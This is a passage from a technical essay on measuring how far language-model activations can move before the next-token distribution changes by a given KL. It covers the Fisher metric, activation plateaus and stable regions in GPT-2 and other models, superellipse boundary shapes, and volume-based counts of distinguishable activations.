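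That is reasonable for finding the directions that matter most, but it is much less useful for measuring a tolerance region, because it gives only a lower limit on the half-widths for the other 4,046 directions. Restricting F to 1,000 tokens also caps its rank at 999, so the method itself produces at least 3,097 null directions. Wang and colleagues report that 1,000 tokens account for almost all of the relevant probability, but they had selected contexts in which the three most likely tokens accounted for at least 70% of it. In Picozzi's measurements of the output metric, the top 512 tokens accounted for 90% on average, and in 94% of contexts even 1,024 tokens accounted for less than 99%.

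Some quantities take less compute than the full set of eigenvalues. For example, averaging ξᵀGξ over a modest number of random vectors ξ with entries of +1 and −1 gives a usable estimate of the sum of the eigenvalues. Mudarisov and colleagues report that computing all their statistics for 32 sequences of 512 tokens takes about 0.8 GPU-hours for a 1-billion-parameter model and 6 for a 9-billion-parameter one.

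Finding the smallest activation change, as measured by G, that changes an output by a given amount requires the inverse of G. This inverse doesn't exist if G has null directions, and it is unstable if some eigenvalues are tiny. The standard remedy is damping, which replaces G with G + αI, where I is the identity matrix. Picozzi typically sets α to 1% of the largest eigenvalue. With this α, the conjugate gradient solver needs at most 85 iterations to reach a relative residual of 10⁻⁶, whatever the width of the network.

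But damping reintroduces a Euclidean threshold. In the example with eigenvalues 4 and 0.04, this rule gives α = 0.04. Using the damped matrix to define the tolerance region would shrink the half-width along the long axis from 1 to 0.71 and give a null direction a half-width of 1 instead of infinity. The result also depends on the coordinates again, unless we transform the added matrix along with G. When Picozzi transformed both, the computed direction agreed with the original to within 10⁻¹². Resetting the added matrix to the identity changed the direction by an amount of order one. Wang and colleagues tie α to the median positive eigenvalue, which protects against uniform rescaling but not against uneven stretching.

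### Predicted and measured KL

Most of the evidence on language models comes from these three papers, all 2026 preprints that list no peer-reviewed venue. Picozzi's code is available only on request.

Picozzi tested the formula on 11 models from six families, with 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Picozzi changed activations at a quarter, half and three-quarters of each model's depth, for 99 combinations of model, depth and prompt. Picozzi computed G before each change and fitted no scale factor afterwards. The ratio of measured to predicted KL had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224. Since half-widths depend on the square root of KL, an ellipsoid based on the worst of these predictions would be about 11% too wide in the direction tested.

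The test shows that, across quite different architectures, there are steps large enough to stand out from rounding error and still small enough for the formula to work. The median shows little beyond this, because in any smooth network the ratio has to approach 1 as the steps shrink. A large discrepancy would have pointed to a mistake in the code or to steps that were too big.

Another of Picozzi's tests is more demanding because the step sizes depended on the model's own activations. It used a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few feature directions, at layer 12 of Pythia-410M. In each of 303 cases, Picozzi set one active feature to zero and compared ½ δᵀGδ with the exact KL over the full vocabulary. The rank correlation with the exact KL was 0.997 for ½ δᵀGδ and 0.896 for how strongly the feature had been active.

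If the autoencoder's feature directions all have unit length, that strength is the Euclidean length of the step. In that case, Euclidean length already put these ablations in roughly the right order, and G put them almost exactly in order. But rank correlation doesn't measure scale, so the predictions could all be 30% too low and still score 0.997. An error of that size would matter for deciding which activations fall within 0.02 nats of each other.

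Mudarisov and colleagues tested ten larger models, with about 1 to 9 billion parameters, by adding random perturbations of several sizes to the hidden states. The quadratic formula predicted KL well at moderate sizes, where the change in output was big enough to measure. When they perturbed along the leading eigenvectors of G instead, the correlation was highest at the smallest sizes and generally fell as the size increased. Numerical noise probably explains the difference, since these models typically ran in 16-bit precision. A random step lies mostly in directions with tiny eigenvalues, so a short one changes the output by less than the noise. A step of the same length along a leading eigenvector has a much larger effect.

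In the same experiment, the slope alone predicted the change in loss on the actual next token about as well as the slope and G together, and G alone did much worse. So the metric suits a tolerance on KL but would be a poor basis for a tolerance on change in loss.

Mudarisov and colleagues also compared steps of equal length inside and outside the space spanned by the leading eigenvectors. The steps inside changed the output by orders of magnitude more at almost every layer. This is the clearest evidence here against a fixed Euclidean threshold ε, since steps of equal length are either all within ε or all beyond it.

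### Choosing a direction

Activation steering, which adds a vector to an activation to change a model's behaviour, offers a practical test of G. In the example with eigenvalues 4 and 0.04, suppose we want to raise the sum of the two coordinates by 1 while changing the output as little as possible. The shortest step that raises the sum by 1 is (0.5, 0.5), which changes the output by 0.505 nats. The step that changes the output least is about (0.01, 0.99), which changes it by 0.020 nats, 25 times less. In general, the step that changes the output least is proportional to G⁻¹q, where q is the gradient of the quantity we want to change. If q is an eigenvector of G, this step is also the shortest, so using G brings no advantage.

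Picozzi used the damped metric to predict the advantage over a Euclidean step for 11 models, three steering objectives, three depths and 12 contexts, each at three step sizes. Of the 3,564 measurements, 3,515 met the inclusion criteria. The median ratio of measured to predicted advantage was 0.967, but the prediction became less accurate as the steps grew. Picozzi also built up larger changes from steps of at most 0.02 nats, recomputing the Euclidean and G-based directions after each step. The Euclidean paths accumulated roughly 11 to 127 times as much KL as the G-based paths.

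A fixed ε implicitly assumes that G is a multiple of the identity matrix, so Wang and colleagues first measured how far G is from the closest such multiple. Their score is the relative error of that approximation, which is 0 if all eigenvalues are equal and 0.71 if half are equal and nonzero and the rest are zero. In GPT-2 Small, the score was between 0.978 and 0.996 at the four layers tested. The ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue was around 5 × 10⁷ to 10⁸, so the longest half-width of the tolerance region was 7,000 to 10,000 times the shortest. The score and the ratio both depend on the coordinates, as explained above, but people apply Euclidean thresholds in these same coordinates.

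They then steered GPT-2 Small and the two 8B models towards different verb forms, such as "runs" in place of "run", until the new form reached 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the two forms' combined probability. They measured the side effect as the KL divergence among all the other tokens. To isolate the contribution of G, they repeated the procedure with a Euclidean direction. The Euclidean direction had a larger side effect, by a median factor of 1.30 in GPT-2 Small, 1.79 in Llama-3-8B and 2.45 in Qwen3-8B. The 8B figures cover early and middle layers. At about three-quarters of the depth of the 8B models, the difference was no longer significant.

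These factors are far smaller than Picozzi's. One reason is probably that Wang and colleagues used G to choose only part of each step. To guarantee progress towards the target, they fixed the component along q at 0.3 of the step's length in GPT-2 Small and 0.5 in the 8B models. In the two-direction example, a fixed share of 0.5 raises the output change from 0.020 to 0.305 nats, which cuts the advantage over the Euclidean step from a factor of 25 to 1.7. Their targets also required large changes in probability, where a second-order formula may no longer apply.

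The Qwen3-8B median of 2.45 covers only comparisons in which both methods reached the target. The Euclidean version reached 23% to 36% of targets, depending on the layer, and the version with G reached 68% to 75%, so the median describes a minority of cases. The experiment supports using G to choose directions, but it does not test whether the KL values that G predicts are accurate.

### Cheaper substitutes

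G takes a lot of computation, and the simplest substitute is UᵀU, where U is the unembedding matrix. UᵀU measures the straight-line distance between logits and is the same in every context, so it needs computing only once. But it weights all tokens equally, regardless of their probability. Raising the logit of a token with probability 0.5 by 1 changes the output by 0.12 nats, while doing the same for a token with probability one in a million changes it by less than a millionth of a nat. Both changes are a distance of 1 under UᵀU. Subtracting the mean logit removes the effect of adding the same amount to every logit, but it does not fix the equal weighting. When applied at an earlier layer, UᵀU also leaves out the effect of the layers in between.

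If J is the Jacobian from h to a later layer, JᵀJ accounts for the layers in between but measures Euclidean distance at that later layer. It transforms correctly if we change coordinates at h, but like any such distance, it depends on the coordinates used at the later layer. If a matrix B changes those coordinates, J becomes BJ and JᵀJ becomes JᵀBᵀBJ. G stays the same because H becomes B⁻ᵀHB⁻¹, which cancels the change in J.

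It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Mudarisov and colleagues scored each token position by the sum of the eigenvalues of its own block of the larger metric, then skipped the layer updates for the 5% to 30% of positions with the lowest scores. This damaged the model's predictions far less than skipping positions at random. It also did consistently but only modestly better than choosing positions by attention weights or by the same score computed from JᵀJ. Weighting by token probability, the step that turns JᵀJ into G, therefore made only a small difference on this task. But ranking positions is a coarse use of the metric, and the result does not show that JᵀJ would give a similar tolerance region.

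A third shortcut keeps H and drops J by passing the hidden state straight to the final normalisation and the unembedding. Mudarisov and colleagues used it to train compressed models to imitate the originals, penalising hidden-state errors according to their effect on this shortened output. They tested three training losses, with 14 matched pairs of runs for each. Final perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, improved in 9 pairs with reverse KL as the main loss and in 10 with a skewed KL. With the ordinary forward KL, perplexity rose by 38 points on average. The paper's summary reports 8 improvements for forward KL, but its run-by-run results show 6 improvements and 8 deteriorations.

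## Larger perturbations: flat regions and sharp boundaries

The metric G describes how the output responds to small steps away from one activation. If that response changes within the distance the tolerance permits, an ellipsoid computed from G can be far too wide on one side of the activation and far too narrow on the other.

### A case where the ellipsoid fails

Suppose an activation is a single number h, and the network chooses between two tokens, giving the first a probability of p = sigmoid(50h) = 1/(1 + e^(−50h)). The difference between the two logits is then 50h. At h = −0.3 the difference is −15, so p is about 3 × 10⁻⁷ and the second token gets almost all the probability.

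With two tokens, G = 50² × p(1 − p), which is about 0.00076 here, so the quadratic rule ½Gs² ≤ 0.02 allows a move of about 7.2 in either direction. But if h increases by only 0.22, p rises to about 0.02 and the exact KL divergence reaches 0.02 nats. If h increases by 7.2, the network gives the first token a probability of almost 1, and the KL divergence is about 345 nats.

If h decreases, p can only fall from 3 × 10⁻⁷ towards zero, which hardly affects KL, so h has to fall by about 1,300 before KL reaches 0.02 nats. The quadratic rule therefore overestimates the tolerance for increases in h by a factor of 33 and underestimates it for decreases by a factor of 180.

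The cause is the factor p(1 − p), which grows about 63,000-fold between the starting point and the point where KL reaches 0.02 nats. At h = 0, where p is 0.5, the rule works well for the same network. It allows a move of 0.008, and the exact KL at that distance is 0.0199 nats.

### KL as an integral

We can correct for the changing Fisher term by adding it up along the way. Let Δz be the change in the logits, and let p_t = softmax(z + tΔz) be the output at a fraction t of the straight line from the old logits to the new ones. Mudarisov and colleagues give the derivatives of KL(p‖p_t) with respect to the logits. The first derivative is p_t − p, which is zero at the start, and the second is the Fisher matrix F evaluated at p_t. Integrating twice gives

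KL(p‖p₁) = ∫₀¹ (1 − t) Δzᵀ F(p_t) Δz dt.

The integral is exact for a change of any size. With F fixed at its starting value, it reduces to the quadratic formula ½ ΔzᵀFΔz. In the sigmoid example, the logit difference changes by 11.1 when h moves by 0.22. For that change, the quadratic formula gives a KL of 0.00002 nats, about a thousandth of the exact value of 0.02 that the integral gives.

The integral corrects only the error that comes from the softmax. It requires the true Δz, and in a transformer the layers between h and the logits are also nonlinear. We could estimate Δz from the Jacobian, as W_U Jδ, but this assumes that those layers respond linearly over the whole step. Running the later layers at h + δ gives the true Δz, but it also gives the new output, so we can calculate KL directly. The integral is therefore most useful for diagnosis. We can compute both the integral and the quadratic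 formula using the Jacobian estimate of Δz, then compare them with the exact KL. If only the integral agrees, the quadratic formula's error comes from the softmax. If neither agrees, at least part of the error comes from the layers.

Picozzi extends the quadratic formula to cubic order and splits the correction in the same way, into one term from the change in the Fisher metric and another from the curvature of the network. The first term is enough only when the remaining computation is linear plus a constant.

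Picozzi also measured how quickly predictions worsen as step size increases, by comparing the predicted advantage of G-based steering over Euclidean steering with the measured advantage. At three increasing step sizes, the measured advantage averaged 91.8%, 86.0% and 75.5% of the prediction, and this percentage fell in all 11 models. Each advantage is a ratio of two KL values whose errors may partly cancel, so the error in KL itself could be larger or smaller than these figures suggest. Mudarisov and colleagues prove that, close to the starting point, the error in their ellipsoid grows with the cube of the step length, but the theorem doesn't give a distance at which the ellipsoid stops being reliable.

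### Activation plateaus in GPT-2

In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) found that real activations in GPT-2 Small tolerate surprisingly large perturbations. They ran the model on 10-token passages of web text and changed the last position's activation after the first layer. In one version, they rotated the activation towards a random direction while keeping its length constant. The KL divergence from the original output barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°, then rose steeply. There was no flat stretch when they started from random vectors drawn from a normal distribution. They called the flat neighbourhood around a real activation an activation plateau.

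*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) studies the same layer, where activations have a typical length of about 56. Rotating a vector of that length by 40° moves it by about 38, which is nearly the average distance between activations from two unrelated passages (about 40). A Euclidean threshold wide enough to merge everything on the plateau would therefore also merge many activations that lead to different outputs.

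However, "barely changed" is a looser standard than 0.02 nats. In related tests, Heimersheim and Mendel used a KL of 0.5 nats to mark a large change, which is 25 times the tolerance used here. If KL grew with the square of the distance up to 0.5 nats, it would reach 0.02 nats a fifth of the way there. On a plateau, that fraction is larger. In the sigmoid example, KL reaches 0.02 nats after a move of 0.22 and 0.5 nats after a move of 0.29, so the fraction is about three-quarters.

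Heimersheim and Mendel also reported that the output changed sooner when they moved an activation towards another real activation than when they moved it in a random direction. This result is now in doubt. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, by Lee and Heimersheim, introduced a better baseline for such comparisons. Earlier work had found that sparse autoencoder errors changed the output much more than random perturbations of the same size, but the errors no longer looked abnormal against the new baseline. In September 2024, Heimersheim noted in an update to the original post that similar baseline effects might explain most of the difference between real and random directions. The plateau result doesn't depend on this comparison, because it comes from applying the same kind of perturbation to real and random starting points.

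Giglemiani and colleagues raise a separate problem with KL. They found that its curve looks like a step even when they perturb the final activation, just before the unembedding, where no layers remain to correct the perturbation. When they instead perturbed the early activation and measured how far the final activation moved in straight-line distance, the curve began as a sloping line, not a flat one. KL or the softmax may therefore create some of the apparent flatness, as in the sigmoid example, where the logits respond linearly.

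This matters if we want to know whether the layers suppress noise, but less so for an output tolerance, which merges activations whose outputs agree, whichever part of the network makes them agree. The sloping line also supports using G, because it suggests that a single Jacobian describes the layers well for some distance. On average, the slope stayed within 10% of its initial value for about 12 units when Giglemiani and colleagues moved towards another real activation and for about 15 units when they moved towards a random point.

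### Stable regions

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024), Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues looked at what lies between two plateaus. They moved in a straight line from one prompt's activation after the first layer to another's, and measured how far the last layer's activation moved. They used models from the OLMo and Qwen2 families with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

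When the prompts called for different continuations, the curve was flat near both ends with a sharp jump between them. The output changed at a roughly constant rate when the prompts were nearly interchangeable, for example when one ended in "a cloud of mist" and the other in "a cloud of dust". Janiak and colleagues concluded that the residual stream divides into stable regions with sharp boundaries, and that similar prompts often share a region.

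The boundaries depend on training. Averaged over 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the curves were almost straight in randomly initialised models and steepened during training. They were also steeper in larger models, and the steepening levelled off earlier in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo than in the 7-billion-parameter one. A steeper average curve could mean that existing boundaries had sharpened or that new regions had formed. In two-dimensional slices through three real activations, smooth gradients became distinct patches whose edges sharpened during training, and a few patches seemed to split.

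These regions are much larger than the polytopes that earlier researchers counted. A polytope is a set of inputs for which the same units in a network are switched on, so a ReLU network computes a single linear function within each one. On a path that crossed one stable-region boundary in Qwen2-0.5B, hundreds or thousands of gate units in the last layer changed sign. Dividing activations by polytope would therefore separate many that an output tolerance groups together.

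Janiak and colleagues didn't estimate the number or volume of the regions. They saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models but not in Gemma, so some language models may not have such clear boundaries.

### Synthetic activations without plateaus

Giglemiani and colleagues tested whether having the right sparse-autoencoder features is enough to give an activation a plateau. They built synthetic activations by replacing the features of real GPT-2 activations with others from the same autoencoder. The simpler kind used features active about as often as the originals, with the same strengths. The second kind also matched the angles between the strongest feature and the others.

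The carefully constructed activations behaved much like real ones when used as destinations. When a real activation was moved towards one, the final activation changed most steeply after about 22 units on average, compared with 21 for a real destination and 26 for a random one. But they failed as starting points, because moving away from them changed the final activation about as quickly as moving away from a random point. The simpler kind did even worse. The autoencoder's reconstruction error explained little of the difference.

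Plateaus surround the activations that the model produces, and a plausible mixture of features isn't enough to create one. Measuring tolerance regions at synthetic or random points will therefore probably give a poor estimate of their size at real activations.

### Where plateaus come from

A transformer layer has an attention block, which brings in information from other token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which then processes each position separately through a layer of nonlinear units. Experiments on GPT-2 Large in 2025 traced plateaus to the MLP blocks. Holding every MLP block's output at its average over the path between two prompts removed the plateaus completely. Doing the same to the attention blocks had only a small effect.

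The plateaus form gradually. Each successive layer flattens the ends of the curve a little more and steepens the middle, so a perturbation that passes through more layers meets a sharper boundary. Layer normalisation doesn't seem to be necessary, since a version of GPT-2 Large without it had almost identical curves. (That version started as a normal model and lost its normalisation in later training, so a model that never had it might behave differently.)

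The MLP blocks' Jacobians were small on the plateaus and peaked sharply at the boundary, much as p(1 − p) grew in the sigmoid example. G contains the Jacobian of all the later layers, so a G computed in the middle of a plateau does not reflect the peak and can make the tolerance region look much too wide.

### The shape of the boundary

Many researchers think that language models represent more features than they have dimensions by giving each feature a direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. This is known as superposition. Each active feature then produces a small false signal along the directions of many others, and in theory a network that computes with these features needs to suppress the false signals while still responding to real ones. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) looked for signs of this suppression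 in the shape of plateaus.

Their main model was Gemma-2-9B, which has about 9 billion parameters. They rotated an early activation a, from layer 2, by an angle α towards a direction u at right angles to it:

a(α) = cos α · a + sin α · ‖a‖ · u.

Here u has length 1 and ‖a‖ is the length of a. The rotation keeps that length constant, so any response comes from the change in direction. The response at each α is the median distance, across 30 short prompts, that the activation at the second-to-last layer moved. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest α at which this median exceeds a threshold.

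Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim first tried a single threshold for all directions. With KL as the response, the most sensitive direction responded up to about 70 times as strongly as the least sensitive. The weakest directions never reached the threshold, and the strongest crossed it almost immediately. They therefore set a separate threshold for each pair of directions, at half the maximum response of the weaker one. This was sensible for comparing shapes, but the resulting boundaries don't correspond to any one output tolerance. At a fixed τ of 0.02 nats, the tolerance region has no limit within the range tested along a direction that never reaches τ.

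For two perpendicular directions with plateau-breaking angles α₁ and α₂, they then rotated the activation towards mixtures, with weights cos φ and sin φ, for φ between 0° and 90°. Each mixture has its own plateau-breaking angle α(φ), which gives a point with coordinates

x = sin α(φ) cos φ / sin α₁ and y = sin α(φ) sin φ / sin α₂.

Finally, they fitted a superellipse, xᵖ + yᵖ = 1. This curve is a circle at p = 2 and bulges towards a square as p increases. A square is the shape we would get if each direction had its own independent threshold. An exponent above 2 means that a perturbation that mixes directions has to go further than it would on a circle before the plateau ends.

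| Directions in Gemma-2-9B | Median exponent | Mean exponent (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive (average difference between prompts that differ in one concept) | 2.30 | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 2.19 | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) |
| MELBO (directions optimised to change later activations as much as possible) | 2.16 | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) |
| Average difference between randomly paired prompts | 2.02 | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) |
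| Random | 2.02 | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) |
| Principal components (the directions in which activations vary most) | 1.97 | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) |

The contrastive concepts included gender, wealth, natural languages and programming languages. The randomly paired prompts are the most informative control, because the researchers built directions from them in the same way but without a shared concept.

The contrastive result also held in Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Yi-1.5-9B. It held when the researchers changed the layer, threshold or prompt source, and when they measured the response with KL. Across these variations, the medians lay between 2.11 and 2.50. When the researchers gradually rotated contrastive directions towards random ones, the exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0.

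The true exponent for features may be higher, because contrastive directions probably only approximate the model's features. In a two-layer toy network with exactly known features, the exponent was between 3 and 3.4 for the true feature directions and between 2.3 and 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them. But the toy network differs from a language model in many ways, and a high exponent alone doesn't show that a direction is a feature. In preliminary experiments, searching for directions with the highest exponents turned up some that didn't otherwise behave like features.

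### Why the region is not an ellipsoid

Every flat slice through the centre of an ellipsoid is an ellipse. If its axes lie along the two chosen directions, dividing each coordinate by the half-width in that direction turns it into a circle, so p is 2. Such a slice can't bulge towards a square, whatever the eigenvalues. A quadratic form also has at most d nonzero eigenvalues. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim point out that it therefore can't single out more feature directions than there are dimensions.

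A tilted ellipse can also give an exponent above 2. If its axes lie between the two directions, the rescaled curve bulges in one quarter of the plane and dips in the next, and the experiment covered only one quarter for each pair. A fairly slight tilt would put the equal mixture where an exponent of 2.3 does, so an exponent above 2 for a single pair is weak evidence against an ellipse. But if tilts went either way equally often, about half the pairs would have exponents below 2. The median of 2.30 over 318 contrastive pairs is therefore much better evidence than any one fit.

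The departure from an ellipse is small in two dimensions. With an exponent of 2.3, the boundary for an equal mixture of the two directions is only 4.6% further out than on a circle. The effect could be large in many dimensions. If the same exponent applied to 768 perpendicular directions at once, the region's volume would be about 2⁴²⁵ times that of the ellipsoid with the same half-widths, which would reduce a count based on volume by roughly 425 bits. Nobody has tested mixtures of that many directions, so this only indicates how much the shape might matter.

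This is all consistent with the quadratic formula for small steps. The later layers and the softmax are smooth in most language models, so the tolerance region approaches an ellipsoid as τ shrinks, provided G has no null directions. The superellipse describes a boundary much further out, at half the maximum response. Where 0.02 nats falls between these two extremes depends on the activation and the direction.

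### Do plateaus require superposition?

In a comment on Heimersheim and Mendel's post, a reader argued that any well-behaved model would produce their results, with or without superposition. If a model predicts well and the right prediction rarely depends on small details of the text, its output must stay nearly constant around real activations, but it need not do so around random vectors that never occur in practice. If the model also reads information along particular directions, a random perturbation will have little effect, because in a high-dimensional space it is nearly perpendicular to all of them.

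Heimersheim agreed that the results didn't establish superposition. He replied that good behaviour explains why we should expect plateaus but not how the network produces them, and that some kind of error correction still seemed necessary. Thresholds in the nonlinear units are one possible mechanism, which would fit the later finding about MLP blocks.

The exponents don't settle the matter either, because a network with only two features, each read by a unit with its own threshold, would also have a squarish boundary without needing superposition. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that plateaus could come from a general robustness acquired in training, or from a mechanism that returns stray activations to the lower-dimensional surface where real ones lie. Heimersheim is an author of all the plateau studies described here, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent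 replications would be.

We don't need to resolve this to measure a tolerance region, since the definition depends only on the outputs.

### Measuring a region that has boundaries

We can find the edge of a tolerance region in a given direction by running the later layers at increasing distances from h until KL exceeds 0.02 nats, then repeatedly halving the interval that contains the crossing. In the sigmoid example, the quadratic rule gives a starting interval of 0 to 7.2, and about 12 runs would locate the true limit of 0.22 to within 1%. A KL of 0.02 nats is usually large enough to distinguish from rounding error.

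The search has to cover both signs of each direction, because the two limits can differ greatly. It should also include combinations of directions, since the half-widths along the axes don't determine how far the region extends between them. Null directions should be searched in the same way, because a direction with no first-order effect in the middle of a plateau may still lead to a boundary.

Searching everywhere would take a lot of computation. For GPT-2 Small, 12 runs for each sign of 768 directions come to 18,432 partial runs of the model for a single activation, without testing any mixtures of directions. We can use G to find the directions that are likely to matter and predict a limit for each, then measure the limits in a sample of directions and mixtures. If the measurements match the predictions, the ellipsoid is a reasonable description of the region. If they don't, we can keep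 G for small steps well inside the boundary and use the measured distances for the boundary. For a longer path, we can recompute G along the way, as Picozzi did.

This kind of search finds only the first point where KL crosses 0.02 nats. KL could fall below 0.02 again further out, for instance if the path passes through a region with a different output and then reaches one where the original output returns. Activations there would also be equivalent to h by definition, so a region measured outwards from h may be only part of the full set.

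## Counting distinguishable activations by volume

We can estimate how many tolerance regions a set of activations holds by dividing the volume of the set by the volume of one region. This takes far less work than finding an actual cover. It also puts the Euclidean threshold and the output tolerance into the same form, so we can easily see where they differ.

### The two formulas

Let S be a set of activations with volume vol(S) in d dimensions. A ball of radius ε has volume ω_d ε^d, where ω_d = π^(d/2)/Γ(d/2 + 1) is the volume of a ball of radius 1, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. For small ε, the number of balls needed to cover S is about

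N(ε) ≈ θ_d vol(S) / (ω_d ε^d).

The covering constant θ_d accounts for overlap. In two or more dimensions, balls can't fill space without overlapping, so the balls in a cover have a larger total volume than S. θ_d is the smallest possible ratio of the two volumes. It is 1 on a line, where the balls are intervals, and 1.21 in a plane. A 1957 theorem by C. A. Rogers implies that it is at most about 10,400 in 768 dimensions, so it adds no more than 13.4 bits.

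The factor ω_d, the volume of a ball of radius 1, matters much more. In 768 dimensions it is about 2⁻²¹¹⁴, so covering a unit box with balls of radius 0.1 takes at least 4,665 bits, compared with 2,551 bits for cubes of side 0.1.

With an output tolerance, the region around h is the ellipsoid ½δᵀGδ ≤ τ, whose half-widths are √(2τ/λ) for each eigenvalue λ of G. Its volume is ω_d times the product of the half-widths, or ω_d (2τ)^(d/2)/√det G, because det G is the product of the eigenvalues. The number of regions per unit of volume is therefore proportional to √det G(h). Adding this up over S gives

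N(τ) ≈ θ_d ∫_S √det G(h) dh / (ω_d (2τ)^(d/2)).

The integral is the Fisher volume of S. The tolerance has exponent d/2 instead of d because KL grows with the square of the distance. The covering constant is the same as before, since a linear stretch that turns the ellipsoids into balls also turns a cover by ellipsoids into a cover by balls. G must have full rank, because a null direction makes det G zero and the tolerance region infinitely long.

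We take the earlier example, in which G has eigenvalues 4 and 0.04, and assume that G is constant over a square of side 10. The table shows both counts before and after we divide the second coordinate by 10 and undo the change downstream.

| | Original coordinates | Second coordinate divided by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Area of the set | 100 | 10 |
| √det G | 0.4 | 4 |
| Fisher area | 40 | 40 |
| Regions at τ = 0.02 | about 385 | about 385 |
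| Balls at ε = 0.1 | about 3,850 | about 385 |

The same cancellation happens for any invertible matrix A. Replacing h by Ah multiplies each small volume by |det A| and changes G to A⁻ᵀGA⁻¹, which divides √det G by |det A|, so the Fisher volume stays the same. For a smooth nonlinear change of coordinates, the factors cancel at each point, with A as the local Jacobian. The Euclidean count lacks the factor √det G, so it changes with the volume.

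If G is constant, the counts are equal at one ε, the geometric mean of the half-widths, which is √(0.1 × 1) ≈ 0.32 in the example's original coordinates. But balls of that radius still have the wrong shape, and the counts no longer match at that ε if a coordinate is rescaled.

Both formulas are leading-order estimates that ignore the edges of S. The output-based formula also assumes that G hardly changes across a region, and it can overcount when distant activations produce the same output. For example, if the first of two tokens has probability sin²(h/2), G is 1 everywhere. The range from 0 to 100π then has a Fisher length of 100π, and the formula gives 786 intervals at τ = 0.02. But the outputs repeat every 2π, so eight tolerance regions are enough if each one includes every activation equivalent to its centre.

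### The density of distinguishable distributions

Balasubramanian derived the same density for his neutral prior over the parameters θ of a statistical model. In his test, described earlier, two parameter values are indistinguishable when the KL divergence between their distributions is at most κ/N, where N is the number of samples and κ = ln(1 − α) − ln β* for the two error rates α and β*.

Balasubramanian defines the volume of indistinguishability at θ as the volume of the set of parameters that are indistinguishable from θ. To leading order, it is the volume of the ellipsoid above, with κ/N in place of τ and the model's Fisher information matrix J in place of G. He covers the parameter space efficiently with these sets and puts a point of equal weight at the centre of each.

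Suppose the parameter space divides into parts in which J is constant. Part i has volume Uᵢ and regions of volume Vᵢ, so it gets about Uᵢ/Vᵢ points. Its share of the total weight is then

Uᵢ √det Jᵢ / Σⱼ Uⱼ √det Jⱼ.

If two parts have equal volume but √det J is three times as large in one, that part gets three-quarters of the weight. The number of samples and the error rates cancel, so the shares stay the same as N grows without limit. The points then merge into a continuous density equal to √det J divided by its integral. A companion paper, *A Geometric Formulation of Occam's Razor for Inference of Parametric Distributions*, constructs this limit rigorously.

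Statisticians call this density Jeffreys' prior, which doesn't depend on the parameterization. *On the minmax regret for statistical manifolds* (2020) describes it as the uniform distribution on a statistical model, with the Fisher volume as its normalizing factor.

The same regions appear if we ask how reproducible a fitted model is. Mastromatteo (2012), in *On the Typical Properties of Inverse Problems in Statistical Mechanics*, imagines fitting a model to T observations, generating T new observations from the fitted model, and fitting again. The probability that the second fit produces a particular different model shrinks roughly as e^(−T·KL), so models within a small enough KL of each other are indistinguishable. He counts distinguishable models by dividing the Fisher volume by the volume of one region, and leaves out the covering constant.

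Mastromatteo also shows that the density can be very uneven. In a model of a magnet where every unit interacts with every other, √det J diverges at the critical point, where the units begin to align spontaneously. In a very large magnet, most of the distinguishable models lie close to that point.

The volume calculation also works when θ is an activation vector instead of a parameter. If the model's output is the next-token distribution, J becomes G, and √det G is the density of distinguishable activations. The tolerance cancels in a prior because only relative weights matter there. A count is the actual number of regions, so it still depends on τ and on how accurate the ellipsoid is at that τ. Equal weighting doesn't carry over to activations, because it expresses a statistician's ignorance of the true parameter, whereas the model's input text determines which activations occur and how often.

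### One coordinate and a binary output

Suppose a single activation coordinate h determines the probability of the first of two tokens through a sigmoid, p = 1/(1 + e^(−h)). Then G = p(1 − p), and the Fisher length of the whole infinite range of h is the integral of √(p(1 − p)). Since dp/dh = p(1 − p), we can change variables from h to p:

∫ √(p(1 − p)) dh = ∫₀¹ dp / √(p(1 − p)) = π.

This is the arc length given earlier for all binary outputs. At τ = 0.02, the same eight intervals, each at most 0.4 long, therefore cover every possible value of h, so identifying an interval takes 3 bits. If the intervals have equal Fisher length, four of them are as follows, and the other four are their mirror images.

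| Range of h | Probability of the first token | Width in h |
|---|---|---|
| Below −3.23 | 0 to 0.038 | Infinite |
| −3.23 to −1.76 | 0.038 to 0.146 | 1.47 |
| −1.76 to −0.81 | 0.146 to 0.309 | 0.96 |
| −0.81 to 0 | 0.309 to 0.5 | 0.81 |

At ε = 0.1, each Euclidean cell is 0.2 wide, so the count depends on how far h is allowed to range.

| Range of h | Cells at ε = 0.1 | Fisher length | Intervals at τ = 0.02 |
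|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 10 | 0.96 | 3 |
| −10 to 10 | 100 | 3.11 | 8 |
| −100 to 100 | 1,000 | 3.14 | 8 |
| Unlimited | Infinite | π | 8 |

The output-based count levels off because the probability can't go below 0 or above 1. For large positive h, √G is about e^(−h/2), so the Fisher length beyond h is about 2e^(−h/2). At h = 10 this length is only 0.013, so increasing h further barely changes the output.

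The steeper function sigmoid(50h), for which the ellipsoid failed earlier, also has total length π. The integral still gives eight intervals because it includes the steep part, which G at a single point did not reflect. A Euclidean threshold of 0.1 is now too coarse, since the cell from −0.1 to 0.1 contains probabilities from 0.007 to 0.993.

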